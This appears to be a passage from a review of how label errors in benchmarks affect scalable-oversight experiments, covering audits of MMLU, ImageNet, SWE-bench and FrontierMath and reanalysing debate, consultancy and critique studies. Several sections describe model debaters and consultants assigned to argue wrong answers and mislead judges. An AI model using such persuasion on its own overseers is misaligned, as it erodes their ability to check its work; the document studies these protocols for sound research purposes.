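In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer.

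The researchers fitted a simulator to seven collections of human ratings, most of them about offensive or abusive language. For each item, the simulator generated simulated human responses and the same number of responses from each of two models. Model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the people. Model B's distribution was shifted by a small random amount on every item. They then calculated how easily a statistical test could tell the models apart under several measures.

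One measure was the mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average response to an item and the people's average. On ratings of toxic comments, with a moderate shift, the smallest total that gave a significant difference was 2,000 responses of each kind, 100 for each of only 20 comments.

This result differs from the theorem mainly because the two define the truth differently. Dorner and Hardt assume that each question has one correct answer, which a single label is usually enough to identify. Homan and colleagues define the truth about an item as the whole distribution of responses, and one response gives little information about that distribution. Suppose responses have a standard deviation of 1 point, model A's average is correct, and model B's average is off by half a point. With one response from each source, A's error averages 1.13 points and B's 1.20, so sampling noise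 hides nearly all of the difference. With 100 responses from each, the errors average 0.11 and 0.50.

Two features of the simulation make extra responses look more valuable than they would be in a typical oversight experiment. First, the models give many responses per item, so extra responses reduce noise in the models' answers as well as the human ones, whereas a judge in an oversight experiment normally gives one verdict. Second, Model B is slightly worse on every item, so a few items are enough to show the difference. The judges in the running example give different answers on only about 31% of questions, so 20 questions would contain only about six that could distinguish them.

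Homan and colleagues report that collecting more items, rather than more responses per item, works better for a measure that counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human average. Their tables only partly support this. At the moderate shift, 100 responses per item was still best for that measure in six of the seven collections, and smaller numbers did best only when the models differed more.

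*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested the kind of accuracy that most oversight experiments use. It simulated responses that fall into categories and scored each model by how often its most common response matched the people's most common response. One response per item, or very few, usually gave the most reliable comparison. With a total of 2,500 responses on the toxicity data, the better model scored higher in 86% of simulated tests when each comment had one response, in 65% when each had ten and in 41% when each had 100. The decline came partly from having fewer comments and partly from using each model's most common response. Using the most common response narrowed the gap between the models, because the worse model's was often right even when many of its individual responses were wrong.

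The result depended on the measure. Total variation compares how often the model and people give each response, so a model that answers "toxic" 60% of the time is penalized if 70% of people do. Reaching significance on the toxicity data took 1,000 responses with 120 per comment under this measure, but 2,500 with one per comment under accuracy. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore recommend collecting more items to test whether a model matches the majority, and more raters per item to test whether it captures the range of opinion.

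The rule for accuracy has an exception when there are many possible answers. On a collection of job-related posts with 12 categories, Pandita and colleagues found that accuracy was most reliable with 100 responses per post. When opinion is spread over a dozen categories, a single response often differs from the most common one, and identifying the most common one takes a large panel. The theorem on two-way questions does not cover this case, which could arise in an oversight experiment that asks judges to choose among many diagnoses or error types.

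## Audits: what relabelling an answer key changes

The formulas show how label errors could affect a comparison, but not how common the errors are in real tests. To find out, researchers audit a published test: they have better-informed people check its labels, correct or remove the faulty items, and score the same systems again. The new scores may be higher or lower, and the systems may rank differently.

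### Which items get checked

Checking every label in a test takes a lot of work, so auditors usually check only those that look doubtful, often because a model's answer contradicts them. This finds errors quickly but makes it hard to estimate how many there are in the whole test.

In the running example, suppose auditors check only the labels that protocol A's judge disputes. With one rater per question, the judge contradicts the label on about 26.2 of every 100 questions. The label is wrong on 12.6 of these and the judge is wrong on the other 13.6. The error rate among the checked labels is therefore 48%, although only 15% of all labels are wrong. If the auditors estimate the overall error rate by counting every unchecked label as correct, they get 12.6%, which is too low because the judge agreed with 2.4 wrong labels that nobody then checked. This undercount grows as the judge shares more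 of the raters' mistakes.

Correcting only these labels also favours A's judge. If errors are independent, it scores 86.4%, above its true accuracy of 84%, because it still gets credit for the wrong labels it repeated. B's judge scores 76.7%, below its true 78%, so A's measured lead is 9.7 points instead of the true 6. The auditors can avoid this by checking every question where either judge disagrees with the key. Both scores are then about half a point too high, but the gap is exactly 6 points because the only wrong labels left are ones that both judges repeated.

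### Early audits of images and exam questions

The best-known early audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples where a trained classifier predicted a different label with high confidence. Five crowd workers then compared the two labels for each flagged example, and the researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers supported the original. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

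The researchers measured their own selection bias on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Experts found errors in 41% of a sample of flagged images and 16% of a sample of unflagged ones. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, the estimated error rate for ImageNet rose from 6% to nearly 20%. But in more than half of the unflagged errors, both the original label and an alternative fitted the picture, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly should have had the alternative instead.

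When Northcutt and colleagues removed the mislabelled images, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same. It changed drastically only when they scored the models on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th when the labels were corrected, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal was inevitable, because a model that matches the wrong label on an image cannot also match the right one. The choice of images may also have contributed, since a ResNet-50 helped flag them and ResNet-50 was among the models that rose most.

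The researchers also simulated noisier tests by discarding correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected accuracy once the share of mislabelled images in the test rose from 2.9% to about 9%. This shows how a ranking could change in noisier data, but not that the published ImageNet ranking was wrong.

A random sample avoids the selection problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Fourteen experts checked them, producing a set called MMLU-Redux. The researchers estimated from this sample that 6.49% of the exam's questions were faulty. In virology the figure was 57%, and the key gave the wrong answer to about a third of the questions.

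The faults had a large effect on scores. On virology, the ten models scored 55% to 60% on the original questions and 86% to 93% on the sound ones.

The evidence that the models' ranking changed is weaker. Gema and colleagues report that one model, Llama 3.1 405B, rose from 16th to first in virology, but the 16th place seems to come from a longer list, and among the ten models compared it started eighth. Only 43 questions remained after the audit. The published scores correspond to 37 to 40 correct answers, and one question separates the four models tied for first from the next three.

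Other changes in the comparison can't be due to labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on human sexuality, for example, rose from 37% to 94%. To produce that rise just by removing questions, the auditors would have had to discard about 60% of them, more than they discarded even in virology.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older tests to make "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They inspected only the questions that at least one of several models got wrong, so their error counts are lower bounds. Across the fourteen text-based tests, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the labels of 26 others, so most of the faults were in the questions rather than the labels. One faulty question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had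 made by changing "is" to "isn't" to create a question with no answer.

In most of the tests, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, so scores rose after the cleaning. Even then, most of the tests had no model with a perfect score. Most models failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", where "it" means the coffee. Developers had been retiring such tests at scores of around 95%, assuming that the remaining failures were all label errors. An experimenter who overestimates label noise can mistake real failures for faults in the key.

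### Faulty keys in mathematics and code

Answer keys for mathematics and code can also contain errors, because people write the reference answers and tests even when a computer does the checking. Experts reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, but second reviews of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

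The true rate was much higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350. The two estimates may count somewhat different kinds of fault, but the difference suggests that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors. Random sampling removes selection bias but doesn't help if reviewers miss the errors in the sample.

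*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's short digest of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. This is expected when answers are open-ended. A model that makes a mistake will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so a wrong key mostly takes points from models that solved the problem. Even if the key had been wrong on the full 42% of problems, systems that were truly right on 84% and 78% would have scored about 48.7% and 45.2%, which is far too low but in the right order. The order could still change if the wrong answers were concentrated on problems that only the better system could solve.

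Code tests have different faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, and a model's change to the code must pass tests that the model cannot see. The set came from an audit in which three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws.

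That percentage applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because nobody checked the other 362. In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.

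Such tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, but they may also favour models that were trained on the original solution and can supply the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled that a parameter the tests required had appeared in a particular version of the software. Faulty tests could therefore change how models rank, but OpenAI did not publish a corrected ranking to show whether they had.

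OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that test too. An automated filter described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents judged that 200 of them were broken, while a panel of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken overall.

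The best published score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. That is more than the number of sound tasks by either count, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the researchers' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some tests accept incomplete solutions, which raises scores instead of lowering them. The net effect of the broken tasks on any one model's score is unknown, because OpenAI did not rescore the models on this benchmark either.

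These faults are mostly different from disagreement between raters. Once someone points out that a test depends on a name nobody mentioned, other engineers can see the problem and fix it, whereas two raters with different thresholds for calling a remark offensive may still disagree after a long discussion. Agreement statistics also can't detect a faulty test, because running the same test twice normally gives the same result.

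### Relabelling a comparison between two judges

The audits so far concern models that answer questions. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) audited labels used to compare two model judges, which is closer to an oversight experiment. One judge, JEV, is a cheap commercial model that gives a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. The other, GPT-6 Astra, is a much more expensive OpenAI model. They compared the two on three tests. In RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two answers. JudgeBench works the same way but concentrates on harder questions of correctness. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether supplied evidence supports an answer.

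Within a subset of 990 items, a member of the research team reviewed all 163 that at least one judge had got wrong according to the original labels. The reviewer also checked 20 items that both judges had got right, and saw neither the labels nor the verdicts. The table shows JEV's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in percentage points:

| Test | Items in subset | Original labels | Human relabelling | Change |
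|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400 | −1.3 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | −14.6 | −16.0 | −1.4 |
| HaluEval | 240 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −3.3 |

Relabelling favoured GPT-6 over JEV on all three tests. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, it widened GPT-6's existing lead, as one would expect if random label errors had been shrinking the true gap. On HaluEval, it moved GPT-6 from behind JEV to ahead. Random errors that are equally common on every item can't reverse the order on average, so either the original labels or chance favoured JEV.

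Chance could plausibly explain the HaluEval reversal, because the judges disagreed on only ten of the 240 answers. The original labels matched JEV on six of them and GPT-6 on four, while the human labels matched JEV on two and GPT-6 on eight, so a net change of four labels reversed the ranking. On all 3,000 HaluEval answers in the study, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 1.1 points under the original labels, so its lead in the subset probably didn't reflect a real advantage.

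HaluEval was also the only test on which scores changed much. JEV's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. Both judges had appeared to be wrong about the same 26 answers, but the reviewers decided the judges were right about 24. On JudgeBench, JEV's score stayed at 78.6% and GPT-6's rose by less than a point.

The audit covered every item in the subset that either judge disputed, so the selection of items does not bias these differences. But because of that selection, the results can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong in the three tests. The 20 control items are too few for that, although the reviewers confirmed 18 of the original labels and reached no clear decision on the other two.

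A greater concern is who did the relabelling. Li and colleagues had planned for two human reviewers but used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, as the second. An author who had already seen the overall results settled the 39 items on which the two reviewers disagreed. On RewardBench, the kappa between the reviewers was only 0.29, and the author settled 21 of 50 items. The human reviewer and the author may also have been persuaded by the same wrong answers as GPT-6, in which case some of its larger lead would come from shared errors.

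### When the auditors disagree

An audit replaces one set of human labels with another, but the new labels can also be wrong, and auditors often disagree. The ImageNet experts initially agreed on 77% of the images they reviewed and settled the rest together. In MMLU-Redux, annotators judged whether each question was faulty, with a kappa of 1.0 for formal logic but 0.64 for human sexuality.

Some of this disagreement comes from the definition of an error. On SWE-bench Pro, the AI agents could study nearby code to see whether it cleared up a vague description. The engineers called more tasks broken than the agents did, and when both found a fault in a task, they sometimes named different ones. A larger panel can't settle whether a description is too vague, because that depends on how much a competent programmer should be able to infer.

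Auditors also have to decide how to treat items they cannot settle, and their choice can change the result. In the JEV study, 36 of the 183 final decisions were "indecisive", for example because both answers were acceptable. The −3.0-point figure for RewardBench gives neither judge an advantage on these items. If the original labels are kept for them instead, JEV scores 93.0% and GPT-6 95.2%, a difference of −2.2 points, and relabelling moves the gap by about one point rather than 1.7.

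Removing unsettled items makes the key cleaner but changes what the test measures. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 questions from a sample of 600 about photographs, including one about whether a baby had socks on, which was impossible to tell. Scores on the remaining 248 measure accuracy only on clear questions.

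## Experiments: the reference labels behind debate, consultancy and critique results

The best-known experiments on debate and critique date from 2022 to 2024. Developers have since replaced models used in them, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, several times, but researchers still rely on the findings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, cites three of these experiments as evidence that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Two of the three took their questions mainly from QuALITY, and the third used it for one of its nine tasks.

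### Where QuALITY's labels come from

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and write questions with four possible answers. Three other people, or five for questions outside the training set, read each text without a time limit and answered its questions. The researchers pooled these answers with the writer's own and took the majority as the label. They dropped questions that had no majority or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. The label differed from the writer's intended answer on about 4% of the original questions.

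The median Krippendorff's alpha across texts was 0.71. If readers who made mistakes chose evenly among the three wrong answers, this corresponds to each reader being right about 88% of the time. Readers earned a bonus for matching the majority, so they had a reason to give the answer they expected others to give, which would inflate alpha.

As a check, three new readers answered 367 of the questions. Their majority answer matched the label on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones, which most hurried readers had got wrong. Some of these mismatches may be label errors. Such errors are probably more common among the hard questions, because a wrong label is one reason a hurried reader's answer might be marked wrong. Debate researchers take their questions from this hard subset.

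Michael and colleagues also filtered the questions, keeping only those on which every unhurried reader had chosen the marked answer. If readers erred independently, this would remove practically all the wrong labels. When three readers who are each right 88% of the time agree on an answer, it would be wrong on fewer than one in 3,000 questions. But on many of the questions, readers could misread the text in the same way. In a sample of 500, about 28% called for interpretation, such as judging how a character feels about the rest of a crew.

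### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. Judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the story. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the marked answer was correct. They called it arguable 10% of the time and thought it wrong 3% of the time, far more often than would be expected if errors were independent. Counting each arguable answer as half right gives a label accuracy of about 92.5%. This figure is rough, partly because one debater in each pair had just argued against the marked answer.

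Judges chose the marked answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). These figures imply 24 and 25 errors, and a gap of 10.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 21. At a label accuracy of 92.5%, independent label errors would shrink any gap to 85% of its size, so the true gap would be about 12 points. The small sample therefore matters much more than the label errors. If the true gap were six points, as in the running example, an experiment of this size would have only about a one in five chance of a significant result, even if every label were correct.

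The researchers read the transcript behind every error. They attributed three of the debate errors (13%) and one of the consultancy errors (4%) to a bad question, which had either a false premise or a plainly wrong answer marked as correct. Without those four errors, the gap would widen to 11.4 points. They also found two debates whose outcomes depended on slight differences in meaning. But they examined only the verdicts that differed from the answer key, so they could not find wrong labels that a judge had agreed with.

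Judges had good reason to match the answer key even where it was wrong. Their instructions were to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and they learned the marked answer after every debate. A judge who noticed a faulty question could still try to guess what the writer had in mind. The two best judges matched the key in all 36 of their debates. If 7.5% of the labels were wrong, judges who always gave the true answer would do this only about 6% of the time. Luck may explain some of the result, since these were the best judges of the group, but Michael and colleagues also say the real ceiling could be above 92.5% because people can guess the intended answer.

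With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −15 to +10 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain as large as the one it found with human debaters. The transcripts also suggest a cause unrelated to labels. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% for a human consultant.

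### Debates between models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. They used hard QuALITY questions for which every unhurried reader had chosen the marked answer and called the question unambiguous. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. For model judges, tested on 400 questions, the figures were 76% and 54%. The difference for human judges was significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048).

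A model judge that could read the whole story matched 92.5% of the labels. If it did not share the labels' errors, the labels must be at least about that accurate. It had probably not memorised them, since model judges without the story scored 48%, no better than guessing. With labels that accurate, independent errors in them could have reduced the measured gap by at most about two points for human judges and four for model judges.

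The labels in the human experiment matter slightly more than this suggests, for two reasons. The 953 test verdicts covered at most 200 questions, so each wrong label affected about five verdicts on average. The researchers also chose 21 of their 30 judges partly by how well they agreed with one another. This avoided selecting people by their score against the answer key, but it could favour judges who make the same mistakes.

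Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' explanations wherever a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest side, usually with badly chosen quotations. In consultancies, judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations out of a dishonest consultant. Better labels would not have prevented either kind of error.

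### Nine tasks with borrowed labels

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) took 128 questions from each of nine existing datasets and reduced each to two answers, the one marked correct and a random wrong one. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read the source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Four models of different strengths served as judges, and the researchers scored them against the datasets' own labels.

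Those labels vary in quality. A program generated the logic problems, so their labels should be almost perfect. A later audit of MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, found faults in about 6.5% of its questions.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was less clear. When the source text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text tasks with nothing hidden, it helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, less accurate.

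Label noise is a poor explanation for this pattern. Kenton and colleagues scored every protocol against the same labels, so random errors would have shrunk debate's leads over consultancy and unaided answering by the same proportion, yet the lead over consultancy was still visible. Random errors at the rate found in MMLU would remove about 13% of a gap, but they could not turn a real gain into the loss seen with Gemini Pro 1.5. Sample size is again a bigger problem, because with 128 questions a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

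Wrong labels could have had more influence on another of the study's findings. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant, or one of the debaters, argue for the answer it preferred. When that answer was wrong according to the key, judges were much more likely to notice in debate than in consultancy. But wrong labels are concentrated among the questions where a strong model disagrees with the key. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the model's preferred answer contradicted the key on 16% of questions. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the model gave the true answer to four in five of those questions, a quarter of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the key. A judge who accepted the model's argument on those questions would be right but would count as misled, and if an opponent talked the judge out of it, debate would be credited with a correct judgment.

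Kenton and colleagues noticed that consultants misled judges more often when the consultants had chosen a wrong answer themselves than when the experimenters had assigned it. They suggest this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Wrong reference labels would have the same effect, and researchers could distinguish the two explanations by auditing the labels for only those questions.

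### Critiques and planted errors

A critique experiment often has no complete answer key, because nobody knows how many flaws a summary or program contains. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people reported more flaws when they had critiques to help them. Those extra flaws could be real, or the critiques could have persuaded readers to report flaws that weren't there. Part of the study avoided this ambiguity by using summaries that people had written to be misleading. The critiques helped readers find these intentional flaws as well as natural ones in summaries by models and people.

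McAleese and colleagues evaluated critiques of code by whether they caught planted bugs and by which critiques contractors preferred. Their trained critic, CriticGPT, and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques overall to those of ChatGPT and of other contractors. The labels for planted bugs are more reliable than the preference ratings because contractors could check each critique against a description of the bug.

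An overall preference depends much more on the rater's own ability. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge it required. Contractors from the same group had missed many of the planted bugs when working without a model's help. A rater who can't find a bug alone may fail to credit a critique that finds it, or may believe one that reports a bug that isn't there. Suppose one critic is better in 70% of comparisons, and raters recognise the better critique 75% of the time. If their mistakes are random, that critic will win only 60% of the votes, which cuts its lead over an even split from 20 percentage points to 10.

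An experimenter who plants a bug in a program knows that the program is faulty, but a program left untouched may already contain a bug. Suppose an experimenter plants bugs in 50 programs, leaves 50 untouched, and does not know that five of the untouched ones are faulty. A critic who finds every bug scores 95%, because five of its correct findings are counted as false alarms. A critic who finds only the planted bugs scores 100%. The ranking is reversed because the mislabeled programs are all ones that only the better critic judges correctly.

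### Expert-checked errors

In most oversight experiments, a judge who rejects a faulty solution for a bad reason gets full credit. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* so that experimenters could check the reason too. It consists of five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified its errors. For some datasets, models introduced flaws when asked to, and experts reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them. For others, the researchers searched for solutions that models had got wrong.

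More detailed labels reduce chance matches, as extra answer options do. If the judges in the running example had to pick the faulty step out of ten, and mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong steps, their six-point gap would appear as 5.0 points instead of 4.2. But experts may be less accurate at identifying the faulty step than at labeling a whole solution right or wrong.

The study measured how well leading models of the time could critique the solutions. It did not compare debate with consultancy. On some tasks the experts still did better than the best model, which supports using their labels to judge models of that generation. A stronger model may find real errors that the experts missed, and scoring it against their labels would then count those findings as mistakes.

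### Debate on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues looked for difficult problems with mechanical labels, but found that most available benchmarks were either noisily labelled or saturated, meaning that models already solved nearly everything. They chose 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer.

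The performance measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts and so penalises a judge who approves everything. If 74% of the proposed answers are correct, that judge has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 43%.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 10.5 to 17.8 |
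| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. They read the last two rows as evidence against a gain larger than about 3 to 5 points, but not as proof that there was no effect.

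Rater disagreement can't explain those two null results, because no rater supplied a label. Random faults in the tests aren't a plausible explanation either. For them to shrink a true gain of 7 points to 1.4, 40% of the labels would have to be wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the programs. A judge whose mistakes were independent of those errors could then score at most about 60%, but the gpt-oss judge scored 78% under consultancy and 79% under debate.

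The size of the gain also changed greatly when the labels stayed the same. Elasky and colleagues took the debates and consultancies from the first row and had a stronger model judge them, with both the original and the simpler prompt:

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 |
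| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 |

The programs, arguments and tests were the same in all four rows, but debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 1.9, which was not statistically significant. A judge who could assess the programs well without help had less to gain from a critic.

Debate scored about 84% in every row. Faulty tests could have capped its score there, which would also narrow the gap between debate and consultancy as consultancy improved. A simpler explanation is that judges adopted the critic's verdicts and so could not do much better than the critic, since the original judge's score under debate was within three points of the critic's own. To know whether the tests also played a part, someone would have to check the programs on which the critic and the tests disagree.

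### What faulty tests could still do

Faulty tests can hide a gain from debate with far fewer errors if those errors fall on programs that only the debate judge gets right. Suppose that, out of 100 programs, only the debate judge is right on 12 and only the consultancy judge is right on five, so debate's true lead is seven points. Each wrong label among those 12 takes a point from debate and gives one to consultancy, so about three of them would reduce the lead to 1.4 points. This could explain the two null results only if the errors were concentrated on such programs for two pairs of models, but not for the pair that gained from debate on the same problems. That is possible because each pair wrote different programs, but nothing in the results suggests it.

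Elasky and colleagues had seen faulty tests distort an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. Judges approved 90% of programs that failed the tests under debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed answer. Language models then reviewed the tasks and flagged problems in 57% of them, most often an ambiguous description. In one task, the date range was defined to include both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them even though they failed the test.

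The researchers argue that faulty tests hurt debate more than consultancy because a critic can win by pointing out that a sound program will fail them. This explanation doesn't fit the 90% figure very well, since such a critic would persuade judges to reject failing programs, not approve them. It fits the dates example better, because both debaters supported a program that matched the description but failed the test.

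They excluded mathematics problems with a single final answer because that answer can be correct even when the reasoning is wrong. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted an unproved step on which the whole solution depended. The final answer happened to be correct, so the critic's verdict counted as correct under the answer key, although nobody had properly justified it. *FindTheFlaws* and similar datasets could catch this kind of failure, which a more accurate list of final answers would miss.

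### Verifiable tasks and tasks of judgment

If the tests are sound, a six-point gap between protocols on a programming task appears as six points. On the filtered QuALITY questions, where label accuracy is 92.5%, it would appear as 5.1 points. The doctors in the HealthBench data disagreed on 22.5% of verdicts. If they erred independently and equally often, their label accuracy was about 87%, and the same gap would appear as 4.4 points. None of these debate experiments used labels like the doctors' verdicts. Their mixed results come from tasks with fairly good labels, where label errors are least able to hide a difference between protocols.

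Correcting for random label errors also does little to settle an uncertain result, because it scales up both the estimate and its confidence interval. The next table uses a label accuracy of 92.5% for the experiments by Michael and colleagues and an assumed, pessimistic 90% for those by Elasky and colleagues. The corrections for the second set also treat macro-F1 as accuracy, which is only roughly right.

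| Comparison of debate with consultancy | Measured gap (95% interval) | Corrected gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10.5 (0 to 21) | 12.3 (0 to 25) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | −2 (−15 to 10) | −2 (−17 to 12) |
| Elasky and colleagues, gpt-oss | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 1.8 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| Elasky and colleagues, smaller Qwen pair | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | −0.3 (−4.3 to 3.9) |

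### Better explanations for the mixed results

Hidden information accounts for some of the variation. A judge who can't read the story depends on the debaters for evidence, and an opponent can supply quotations that a dishonest consultant leaves out. Kenton and colleagues found clear gains over unaided answering only where the judge lacked the source text. But hidden information isn't sufficient for debate to help, since they also note that earlier human debates on QuALITY, limited to one or two turns, did not improve judges' accuracy. It isn't necessary either, because three of the pairings Elasky and colleagues tested gained from debate even though the judge could see the whole problem.

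The quality of the critic better explains the results for those pairings. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. Judges in those two pairings also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. In a sample of correct verdicts by the gpt-oss judge, the share that included independent checking fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% under debate. This evidence comes from reading transcripts and uses the tests only to decide which verdicts were correct. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings and only the strongest models were given logic puzzles.

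The choice of baseline also matters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that debate's lead over consultancy with assigned sides shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when, half the time, they hear only the wrong one. In their small test on school mathematics problems, consultancy did worse at rewarding honesty than an unaided judge, so a protocol can beat consultancy by a wide margin and still be no better than having no protocol.

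In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, and let them question it about difficult problems. Showing them arguments for both answers first made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On its general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the success may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the rest.

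## Agreement studies: model judges compared with human raters

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, and no program can supply one. Researchers who want to use a model to judge such tasks usually run an agreement study. Several people and the model label the same items, and the researchers compare how often the model agrees with a person to how often two people agree. If the figures are close, they often conclude that the model judges as well as a person.

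Comparing a model judge with human raters is fair only if both are measured against the same kind of label. Some studies compare the model's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between pairs of raters. The majority label is easier to match than one rater's labels, so this comparison makes the model look better than it is.

### MT-Bench and 21 later judges

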